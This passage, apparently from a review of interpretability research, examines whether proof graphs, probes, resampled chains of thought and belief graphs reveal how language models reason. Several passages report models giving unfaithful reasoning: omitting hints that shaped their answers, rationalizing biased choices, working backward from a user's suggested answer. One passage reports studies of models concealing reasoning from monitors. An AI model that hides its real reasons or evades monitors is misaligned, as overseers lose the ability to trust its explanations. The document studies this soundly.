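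An earlier study, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023), found a similar order. It introduced MechanisticProbe, which reads a reasoning tree from a model's attention instead of its hidden states. The probe first classifies each statement as needed for the proof or not, then classifies the needed ones by their height in the tree. On ProofWriter problems with at most one inference, the probe's results suggest that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had identified the needed statements by layer 2, while their heights became readable gradually up to the middle layers. Hou, Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to find, for example, the fifth-smallest of sixteen numbers. Its lower layers attended to the five smallest numbers, and its top layers attended to the fifth-smallest.

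Zhong and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TACO, a set of programming problems. Neither includes proof graphs, so they used GPT-5 mini to extract a graph from each worked GSM8K solution and a program to derive one from the code dependencies in a reference solution for each TACO problem. The layer pattern on GSM8K resembled the one on ProofWriter. But each graph reconstructs the logic of one solution, and the model being studied may solve the problem another way, as Haiku did when it added without carrying.

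### Other ways to get a high score

A probe may succeed because of a claim's wording. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues ran two controls. One gave the model each claim without the facts and rules, and the other replaced the hidden states with simple word-frequency features. Both controls did much worse than the main method on ProofWriter, though they were slightly stronger on GSM8K, where the wording is more informative.

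The first control cannot detect one cue, repeated wording. "Fiona is cold" appears word for word among the facts, while "Fiona is red" does not. If a model only registered this repetition, premises would be easy to tell from conclusions, and the cue would disappear when the facts were removed. But repetition can't put the derived claims in order among themselves, and the depth probe's errors were of broadly similar size at every depth, so repetition is probably at most part of the explanation.

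The probe might also do the work itself. Suppose a hidden state stores 36 along one direction and 59 along another. A weighted sum can add them and output 95 even if the model never does. Researchers keep probes simple to limit this, but as the example shows, even the simplest linear probe can compute something new. Hou and colleagues used a classifier that labels each case by its most similar training examples, and ran the same probe on a network with random weights. They then rescaled the result:

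score = (F1 − F1 of the random network) / (1 − F1 of the random network).

When GPT-2 had to find the second-smallest number, the probe identified the relevant numbers with an F1 of 0.968. On the random network it reached 0.486. Rescaling to remove what the probe can extract from the input and the architecture alone gives a score of 0.937. Zhong and colleagues instead shuffled the correct depths and distances, and the scores fell almost to zero. That is weaker evidence, because no probe, however powerful, could predict random labels on new problems.

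Even if the model did compute the information, it may not have used it. Some of Hou and colleagues' results show how far a probe's score can differ from a model's accuracy. The figures below are percentages, with probe scores rescaled as above.

| LLaMA on | Model's accuracy | Probe: needed statements | Probe: heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
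| ProofWriter, 24 statements, after fine-tuning | 100 | 17.3 | 94.4 |
| School science questions | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |

After fine-tuning, LLaMA answered every ProofWriter question correctly, although the probe could tell little from its attention about which statements were needed. On the science questions, the probe identified the needed statements almost perfectly, but the model got nearly half the answers wrong. So a readable tree doesn't guarantee a right answer. A low probe score also doesn't show that the model ignored the relevant facts, because the probe averages over all the attention heads in a layer and could easily miss a few that matter.

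The score for heights tracks LLaMA's accuracy more closely than the score for needed statements does, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.27 across random samples of ProofWriter problems. Altering an irrelevant statement also disrupted LLaMA less on problems where the heights were easy to read. These are correlations, and they may arise because problems that are easy for the model are also easy for the probe.

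Hou and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 by removing attention heads. Removing the 10 percent most selective about the size of a number lowered accuracy considerably, whereas removing 40 percent, starting with those most selective about position, had little effect. They conclude that GPT-2 reasons by following the tree, but the experiment supports a weaker claim, because any method of finding the fifth-smallest number has to compare sizes, even one that never picks out the five smallest first.

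### A small network that works backward

A much smaller network allows a stricter test. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in 16-node trees. The network receives a shuffled list of the tree's edges, a goal and the root, and writes out the path from root to goal. It got the entire path correct for 99.7 percent of 15,000 unseen trees.

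The researchers worked out how it chooses each next node:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so that every node's position also holds its parent. The network also copies the goal to the last position in the text.
2. In the second layer, the head looks up the goal among the ends of the edges and brings back its parent.
3. Each later layer repeats the lookup from the node just found, climbing one more level toward the root. With six layers, the network can climb five edges.
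4. Once the climb reaches the node where the written path currently stops, the node found just before it is the next one to write.

A probe supports the first step, since it could read an edge from the edge's end position almost perfectly after the first layer (F1 of 1.00) but not before (0.11). For the climb, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity that should mean the same thing. If the head in the fourth layer only supplies the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. When they swapped each head's output in this way, the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This shows that little else in a head's output matters for the answer, whereas a probe can show only that the output contains the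 node.

On longer paths, the network also uses fragments of the path that it assembles at the positions of commas and other tokens it no longer needs. It later joins these fragments to the climb from the goal. A probe recovered the fragments with an F1 of about 0.93. Replacing them with fragments from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges and hardly any at five, but a large effect on longer ones. If the network assembles fragments on short problems too, as seems likely, a probe can read the same kind of information both when the network needs it and when it doesn't. A single overall probe score would not distinguish the two cases.

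A cruder mechanism in the last two layers raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, because a dead end is usually the wrong choice on a long path. This makes a continuation somewhat more likely without establishing that it leads to the goal. The network therefore supports an answer step by step within its reach, and beyond that it relies partly on a weak general consideration.

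A recovered proof graph shows which statements support which, but not the order in which the model worked through them. The network writes its path from root to goal but finds it by searching from goal to root. A probe that recovered every node's place in the tree would give the same result if the network had searched in the other direction. Similarly, a recovered proof that Fiona is nice would have the same links whether the model started from "cold" and applied rules or started from "nice" and looked for what would make it true.

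Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up, and their network uses one token for a node at the start of an edge and another for the same node at the end of an edge. They say it is unclear whether large language models trained on ordinary text use similar mechanisms.

### Steering a model toward the known proof

For large models, Zhong and colleagues first compared the probes' scores with the models' answers. On ProofWriter, the depth ordering and the final conclusion were easier to read when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly or ran out of space. But the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped substantially, and the researchers say a recoverable graph is not enough for a correct answer.

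They then followed the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 variants while they wrote their answers, measuring at successive points how well the probes recovered the graph and how many problems the model had already solved. Graph recovery tended to rise before correctness did, and the variants with better graph recovery generally solved more problems. The two measures matched most closely on ProofWriter and less closely on GSM8K and TACO. Since the models write out intermediate steps, a written "Fiona is red" could both make the graph easier to recover and help the model reach the answer. The timing alone can't separate these effects of the written text from an influence of the internal graph on the answer.

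The steering experiment also changed the hidden states. At chosen points in an answer, the researchers slightly adjusted the states in layer 21 of Qwen3-4B so that the readings for depth, distance and links would fit the known graph better. The model then continued writing from the altered states, and some answers that had been wrong came out right.

This is evidence that the directions the probes read, or something close to them, can affect the answer. Zhong and colleagues do not report the effect of an equally large push in a random direction, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. The comparison matters because, on a true-or-false question, any disturbance that flips a wrong answer corrects it. The adjustment also relies on the correct proof, so it may give the model information about the conclusion that it had not worked out itself. A more specific test, similar to the swap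 of "Texas" for "California", would be to steer the model toward a different proof with a different conclusion and check whether it gave that conclusion.

### The correct path behind wrong answers

If a recovered path is what makes an answer right, it should be weaker or missing when the answer is wrong. In October 2026, Aswal and Hudelot tested a version of this idea in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts with its answer masked and fills it in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. They used DiffuGPT-M, which has about 355 million parameters, and ran it for 64 steps.

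They trained it on questions about invented categories. A question might state that Bob is a yerpus and every yerpus is a zumpus, along with many irrelevant facts, and then ask which of two further categories Bob belongs to. The right answer follows from a chain of two to five links.

Their method estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the model's preference for an answer. They compare the hidden states at a layer with and without the question, move from one to the other along a straight line, and record how sensitive the answer's score is at points along the way. A position's attribution is

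(state with the question − state without it) × average sensitivity,

summed over the numbers in its hidden state. The attributions of all positions add up to the total difference the question makes to the score. To isolate the choice between the two categories, the researchers subtract the attributions for the wrong answer from those for the right one.

They then calculated what share of the positive support among the stated facts fell on the correct chain, minus the share expected by chance. For example, if the chain made up 20 percent of the words in the facts and received 35 percent of the support, the result would be 0.15. The actual average was 0.150 for the 286 successes and 0.138 for the 69 failures, a difference well within chance (p = 0.53). For the successes, they also compared the chain with randomly chosen facts, which averaged −0.020. They left out the remaining 145 answers,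 which named the wrong subject or a category that wasn't on offer.

Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly, so its errors come from how it uses them. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. As they acknowledge, their method measures sensitivity to the question and does not identify the mechanism that produces the answer. With 69 failures, they could also have missed a modest difference. In those failures, the facts the model cited in its answer received more attribution than the other facts. But where the cited chain differed from the correct one, the data could not show which received more.

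The result counts against treating a recovered path as a sufficient cause of a right answer, though the path may still be necessary. Someone who dates the letter by its mention of new pence but misremembers the year they were introduced relies on the right sentence and still gets the wrong date. A map of which sentences mattered would look much the same for this reader as for one who remembered the year. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to intervene on the inference itself, for instance by replacing the model's internal representation of "Bob is a zumpus" with one that puts Bob in another category and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

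## Which written sentences carry the answer

A chain of thought is the most obvious justification graph a language model provides. Its sentences are already claims, words such as "so" and "because" mark some of the links, and we can read it without a probe. Researchers can also easily delete or rewrite a sentence and let the model continue. When they do, they often find that the sentences that justify an answer differ from the ones that change it when edited.

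### Two graphs over the same sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, for a total of 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal instead. That gave 419,430, which needs 19 bits, the correct answer. The model noticed the conflict, rechecked its arithmetic, and eventually explained that the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

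A semantic graph of this text links each sentence to the ones it follows from. It runs from the conversion formula to 419,430 and then to 19. Sentence 13 doesn't really belong in it, because deciding to convert a number is no reason to think that the number has 19 bits. A causal graph links each sentence to the ones that would change if it were different. Sentence 13 is the turning point in this graph, because the model's chances of a right answer had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply there. The semantic graph reconstructs the logic of the answer, while the causal graph reconstructs the psychology behind it, or at least the part that passes through the text.

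### Resampling a chain of thought

To find the causal links, Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The twenty chains averaged 144 sentences.

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after the sentence, make it give a final answer each time, and compare the answers. When the researchers did this 100 times at each point, calculations changed the answers most. But a sentence may matter because it leads the model to write something decisive later, and interrupting the model prevents that. In the binary example, this method missed the importance of sentence 13.

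They therefore let the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence *S*, the procedure is:

1. Keep the text up to and including *S*, let the model complete it 100 times, and record the distribution *p* of final answers.
2. Go back to the point just before *S* and let the model write 100 new continuations, each starting with some new sentence *T*.
3. Keep only the continuations in which *T* differs in meaning from *S*. A separate model turns both sentences into lists of numbers, and the researchers count them as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data.
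4. Record the distribution *p*′ of final answers in those continuations and compute

importance(*S*) = Σ *p*′(*a*) ln [*p*′(*a*) / *p*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The third step matters because a model that would have written much the same sentence anyway has not really lost it.

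Another language model sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations, 16 percent were plans, and 14 percent expressed uncertainty, as in "Wait, I made a mistake". By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more on average than calculations or recalled facts. The researchers call such influential sentences thought anchors. They found the same ordering in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

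### A short trace with invented rates

The following trace and all its rates are invented. A shop takes 20 percent off a jacket, then another 10 percent off the reduced price, and the question is what the total discount is. The right answer is 28 percent and the tempting one is 30. The model writes:

- **A:** Adding the discounts would be quick, but let me check with an actual price.
- **B:** A £100 jacket costs £80 after the first discount.
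- **C:** Ten percent of £80 is £8, so the final price is £72.

| Sentence | Chance of "28" if forced to answer, before → after | Forced-answer importance | Chance of "28" if allowed to finish, different sentence → this one | Importance by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.40 → 0.95 | 1.14 |
| B | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.55 → 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.08 |

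For A, the last entry is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) = 1.14. Once the model decides to check with an actual price, it nearly always gets to 28, even if it replaces B with another method, such as multiplying 0.8 by 0.9. But the semantic graph runs from B to C to the answer and leaves out A.

A low score for C doesn't mean that the model could do without the calculation. Resampling lets the model redo the calculation in different words, so the method measures how replaceable a sentence is. Testing whether the answer needs C's content would require stopping the model from writing any equivalent, which might well bring back 30.

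The small scores are also imprecise. If only 17 of the 100 new continuations for B began with a different sentence, the estimate of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the gap being measured. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when few replacements differ from the original, and calculations are among the sentences whose replacements differ least.

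### From one sentence to another

The same resampled texts can link pairs of sentences. The importance of *S* for a later sentence is the share of continuations that contain a similar sentence when *S* is present, minus the share when a different sentence replaces *S*.

In one of the incorrect texts, the question was how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a book numbered from 1 to 488. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights and subtracted to get 89. That subtraction raised the chance of the next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. That sentence then raised the chances of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32 each.

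In a semantic graph, the subtraction doesn't support the doubt, and if anything the doubt counts against the subtraction. A causal arrow can therefore run from a claim to an objection to it. The error was in the total of 187, which includes 48 fours in the units place when there are 49 (4, 14 and so on up to 484), so the right answer is 90. Tracing the semantic graph backward from 89 leads to this false premise. The strongest causal links run through the doubts and help explain why the model kept checking, but not why its answer was wrong.

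Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences using the model's attention. For each attention head, they measured how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four places later, and picked out the heads whose attention was concentrated on a few sentences. These "receiver heads" attended mostly to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. On a separate set of problems, removing the 512 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64 to 28 percent. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37 percent, so the receiver heads matter more, but not by much.

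Attention to a sentence doesn't show that it had an effect, so they also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. This estimates direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The links from the two methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given that the methods measure different aspects of causation and resampling is noisy. But with correlations this low, two causal graphs of the same text could differ in most of their links. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

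### Comparing what a step needs with what it uses

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures how far the two kinds of graph differ. For each step in a chain of thought, a language model lists a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question. The result is a directed hypergraph whose links are what Berker calls y-support. Steps with a route to the answer are "answer-reaching", and the others are "off-path".

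They then consider five views of the graph. In each successive view, the steps can draw on less of the earlier text, but they can always use the question.

| View | Answer-reaching steps use | Off-path steps use | The answer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | all earlier steps | all earlier steps | all steps |
| F_Y | all earlier steps | supporting steps | all steps |
| H | supporting steps | supporting steps | supporting steps |
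| H_Y | supporting steps | no earlier steps | supporting steps |
| B | no earlier steps | no earlier steps | no steps |

Moving down the table divides the model's total dependence on its own text into parts. In practice, Liu and colleagues calculate two numbers for each step and for the answer:

- D₁ is the divergence between the model's predictions given all earlier steps and its predictions given only the supporting steps.
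- D₂ is the divergence between its predictions given only the supporting steps and its predictions given no earlier steps.

D₁ and D₂ are both sums over the tokens of the step. The unfaithfulness score of a whole response is its total D₁ divided by its total D₁ + D₂. The inefficiency score is the share of D₁ + D₂ that comes from off-path steps.

To test the first score, they gave Qwen3-30B private information and told it not to mention this in its reasoning. When they gave it its own earlier answer and said that an expert considered the answer correct, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent on MATH, while the score for the whole response did not rise. When they instead gave it an outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole response rose from 17.7 to 18.9 percent on MATH and from 26.0 to 32.8 percent on questions that combine facts from several documents. The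 score therefore rises roughly where the model would be expected to use the private information, although the changes on mathematics are small.

The inefficiency score depends heavily on which responses are included. For the same model on MATH, it was 35.6 percent in a comparison of prompts that encouraged or discouraged digressions, but 8.4 percent in a comparison of ways to extract the graph. The first comparison probably included only responses with off-path steps, because one of its prompts asked the model to elaborate on those steps.

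Models tended to be less certain of their answers when the answer step had a higher unfaithfulness score, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Neither score consistently distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers deleted all the off-path steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

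This seems to conflict with the importance of plans in *Thought Anchors*, because a plan like sentence A would usually be off-path. The results probably differ because the studies intervened at different times. Liu and colleagues deleted steps from finished texts, which still contained the calculations that a plan had prompted. Bogdan and colleagues changed the plan before the model had written those calculations.

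Three language models extracted very similar semantic graphs from the same responses, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 for the links. The graphs are therefore reproducible, though the three models could all make the same mistakes about what follows from what.

The term "unfaithfulness" overstates what the score measures, because D₁ counts all dependence on steps outside the supporting set, including dependence on earlier steps for notation and layout. The score also covers only the model's dependence on its written steps. If a model settled on an answer from the question alone and then wrote a derivation, both D₁ and D₂ would be close to zero at the answer step, and we could learn very little from their ratio.

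Liu and colleagues also tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason more faithfully. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised unfaithfulness on MATH from 17.3 to 19.8 percent. Their best method still raised it, to 18.3 percent. They had more success reducing inefficiency, which fell from 13.3 to 10.0 percent when they trained the model on texts without the off-path steps.

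### Graph shape and influence between tokens

A purely semantic graph may still be useful for predicting accuracy. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) grouped the passages of long chains of thought into steps and had a language model repeatedly judge whether each step supported, contradicted or was independent of each later one. The contradictions in their graphs are close to Pollock's rebutting defeaters. They tested three reasoning models on difficult science questions with three styles of prompt. Accuracy correlated with the density of links (0.68), the share of steps that lead to several others (0.67) and the share that draw on several others (0.68).

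Recalculating the correlations from the paper's nine reported averages, one for each pairing of model and prompt style, gives the same results, so the correlations compare conditions. They don't show that answers with denser graphs were right more often within a condition. Worked examples in the prompt made the reasoning more linear and the answers less accurate, so the prompt could have caused both. Xiong and colleagues did not alter any steps to see whether the answers changed.

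*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces the prompt's influence on the answer through the text the model generates in between. Earlier methods counted only the prompt's direct effect on each generated token. Walker and Ewetz estimate the effect of every earlier token or sentence, including the model's own. They set negative effects to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each token sum to 1. They then add up the influence along every route, as Ameisen and colleagues did for features inside a forward pass.

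Suppose an answer gets 0.3 of its influence directly from prompt sentence P and 0.7 from a written step. That step gets 0.6 of its influence from P and 0.4 from another prompt sentence, Q. The total influence of P on the answer is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and that of Q is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A method that measured only direct effects would assign Q zero influence.

On small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the method was better than direct attribution at giving each necessary sentence of a math problem its share of the credit in 17 of 20 comparisons. In all 80 main comparisons, deleting the prompt sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the original output faster than deleting the ones direct attribution ranked highest.

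Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Some of its simplifications matter for justification. The graph sets negative effects to zero, so it can't show a consideration that counted against the answer. It also rescales the weights to sum to 1, even for a token that the model would have written in almost any context, which hides how much each token depended on earlier text.

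### Detecting a wrong step from its internal graph

A graph of sentences doesn't show how the model produced any one of them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built an attribution graph for each written step and tested whether it could predict that the step was wrong. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with layer-by-layer transcoders and summarized each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, how densely they were connected, and how certain the model's prediction was. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to tell right steps from wrong ones.

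The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance (in percent) that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph method | Best other method | Right steps flagged in order to catch 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
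| School math problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

So the graphs contain information about errors, but the last column shows that the method would be a poor automatic checker outside arithmetic. The researchers also say it takes too much computation for practical use.

The classifier also transfers badly. It scored 57.0 on school math problems when trained only on arithmetic, and a worse-than-chance 45.8 on true-or-false expressions when trained only on school math. It seems to learn what mistakes look like in one kind of task, with little sign that it recognizes bad inferences in general. The pattern of connections was the least important part of the arithmetic graphs. Removing the measures of that pattern lowered the score only to 90.9, while removing the measures of individual features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3.

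In one case, Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct an error. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It worked out 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph for that step contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147, so the feature was necessary for the mistake. But a feature in the last layer is very close to the output, so the experiment doesn't explain what led the model to multiply too early.

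### Reasons left out and reasons added afterwards

A graph of written sentences has no node for a consideration that the model used but never wrote down. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts in which the right option in every worked multiple-choice example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a set of 13 tasks.

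In the same year, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks. On some, the answer seldom changed, which suggests that the model had not needed the written reasons to reach it. On most tasks they studied, larger models depended less on the text than smaller ones.

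Models trained to reason at length also fail to mention some of what influences their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in questions and examined cases where the model had evidently used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Suppose someone adds "I think it's from 1972" to the letter from the first section, and the model adopts that date but justifies it in writing by the new pence. The semantic graph of its text would be flawless but would omit the remark that determined the answer.

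In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found contradictions without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first. Sometimes a model said yes to both and argued for each answer. They found such unfaithful pairs at a rate of 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same model can therefore look very faithful on one test and quite unfaithful on another.

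Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku derived a premise from its conclusion. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, which Haiku cannot compute unaided, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that the result was therefore 4. According to the attribution graph, it had obtained the 0.8 by working backward from the suggested 4. The text looks like an ordinary derivation, as does Haiku's account of carrying the 1, but here the written steps are also false.

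Probes can look for a decision before it appears in the text. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), Afzal, Matthes and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its chain of thought would end in the right answer. The probe did well even before the model had written a word, but it may mostly detect how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to read the final answer itself in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy recall questions, the probes could read the answer long before the text revealed it, and the models kept reasoning as if undecided. On difficult science questions, there was more evidence that the answer developed along with the text. Remarks in which the model changed course appeared mostly in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably, which fits the importance of uncertainty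 in *Thought Anchors*.

Even when a probe can read the answer early in a text, later sentences may still matter, because the probe may have found a leading guess that they could still overturn. Resampling can check this. Bogdan and colleagues stopped analyzing a text once more than 98 percent of its continuations gave the same answer, and sentences after that point can hardly have changed the answer.

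### Problems too hard for a single pass

A model can answer many of the questions in these studies without writing any reasoning first. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on a hard enough problem, the text must carry part of the computation, because a single forward pass allows only a limited number of steps in sequence.

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer from one that computes it. They repeated earlier experiments on concealed reasoning but made the tasks harder, and the models then had to write out the reasoning they had previously been able to hide.

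The invented jacket trace suggests a way to measure how much the text contributes. After sentence A, the model gives 28 percent as the answer in 0.95 of its completed answers but only 0.35 of its forced ones. The difference of 0.60 comes from what the model writes between sentence A and its final answer. If the forced and completed answers agreed from the start, the written steps would have added nothing to the accuracy.

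Even a large difference wouldn't show that each sentence does what it appears to do. Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which deleting or rewriting many of the sentences had a limited effect on accuracy. A model could also write out a long calculation but omit why it chose that calculation. If a hint led it to count the 4s in the page numbers by a particular method, the text would have to include the counting but not the hint.

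## Building a graph of beliefs by questioning the model

A chain of thought contains only the reasons that the model wrote down. Researchers can look for more by asking the model why an answer might be true, whether it accepts each reason it gives, and what supports those reasons. They can then arrange the replies in a graph. The clearest attempt is REFLEX, a system that Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) presented in *Language Models with Rationality*. They count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

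### From questions to a repaired graph

REFLEX answers multiple-choice questions. For each question, it builds a graph as follows:

1. It turns every answer option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It has the model generate a few premises that together would entail the statement.
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement, and records the model's confidence in each reply.
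4. It repeats this for the premises, and for the negation of every statement, down to a fixed depth.
5. It adds rules that a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values and that exactly one option should be right.

The resulting graph has more than 350 nodes on average, and the replies in it often conflict. A MaxSAT solver then looks for the way to label every statement true or false that has the lowest total penalty. The penalty for going against one of the model's replies, or breaking a rule, equals the confidence attached to that reply or rule. Finally, REFLEX discards any rules that the labels break.

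Suppose the question is whether the loaf in the letter had a decimal price (the numbers here are invented). The model affirms that the price is in new pence (0.9), that new pence are decimal (0.8), and that these premises imply a decimal price (0.95). But when asked directly, it denies that the price is decimal (0.3). These replies contradict one another, so at least one must be wrong.

| Reply given up | Cost |
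|---|---|
| The price is not decimal | 0.30 |
| New pence are decimal | 0.80 |
| The price is in new pence | 0.90 |
| The premises imply a decimal price | 0.95 |

The repair with the lowest penalty, 0.3, reverses the answer. If the model had denied the conclusion with a confidence of 0.85, the solver would have kept the denial and dropped the premise "new pence are decimal". Beliefs about conclusions can therefore change beliefs about premises, as well as the reverse, although diagrams of the graph show arrows from premises to conclusions.

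The reversal can also look more decisive than it is. Kassner and colleagues give each complete set of labels a probability proportional to e^(−cost). In this example, the winning set has a probability of only 0.25, and the sets in which the price is decimal total 0.51.

The graph shows that the model's other stated beliefs support a decimal price. It doesn't explain why the model first said "no", because that answer didn't come from the graph. Even a "yes" wouldn't have shown that the premises produced the answer, since the model affirmed them in reply to separate questions. REFLEX therefore gives a logical reconstruction of the model's belief, while a reason log of the kind Chalmers proposes would have to record what formed it.

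The graph is also a psychological reconstruction of how the combined system of model and solver reaches its final answer, because the solver's labels determine that answer. The same was true of Doyle's program. Kassner and colleagues call their explanations faithful only in this sense and make no claim about the language model's internal reasoning.

### More consistency, about the same accuracy

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on 1,623 questions from three datasets. The language model was Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters and was developed to generate and check arguments of this kind. They measured consistency by calculating how often the system believed a rule's conclusion when it believed the premises.

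| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, model alone → REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone → REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is nearly automatic, because the solver is designed to minimize violations of the rules. It can also raise the consistency score by rejecting a rule's premise, since the rule then no longer counts. Accuracy is a more independent test, and it changed by at most one percentage point, so the repairs must have spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected. When Entailer's direct answer conflicted with its other stated beliefs, then, those beliefs were not much more reliable than the direct answer.

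The researchers examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers on EntailmentBank. In about 30 percent, the graph lacked a rule that it needed. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung because its graph left out the fact that people have two. In about another 30 percent, the solver left a false belief in place. Some generated rules were also bad. In one, the premises "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" led to the conclusion that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

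### Room for weak reasons, but no question that finds them

This kind of graph adds up the weights of broken rules, so it can represent holistic justification better than Pollock's system can. Suppose each of the letter's hundred habits has its own rule of weight 0.05 leading to a date after the changeover. If the habits are certain, rejecting the date means breaking all hundred rules, for a total cost of 5. Under the e^(−cost) formula, the date has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993, the same figure we got by adding log-odds. The graph needs only a hundred links, whereas Pollock's rules would require a link for every sufficient combination of habits.

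But REFLEX would be unlikely to find those links. It prompts the model for premises that together entail a statement, then prompts it again to check whether they do. A casual sign-off does not imply that a letter dates from after 1971, so a model that answers correctly would reject the link. The questions therefore tend to produce step-wise justifications even for a belief that rests on a hundred small considerations.

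### Who supplies the links

REFLEX combined ideas from several earlier systems. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) introduced a "belief graph" in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* to show how a model's beliefs depend on one another. They concluded that the models they tested had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. *BeliefBank* (2021), which shares four authors with REFLEX, already used a solver to repair a model's answers, but people had to write the rules. It also fed selected beliefs back to the model as context for new questions.

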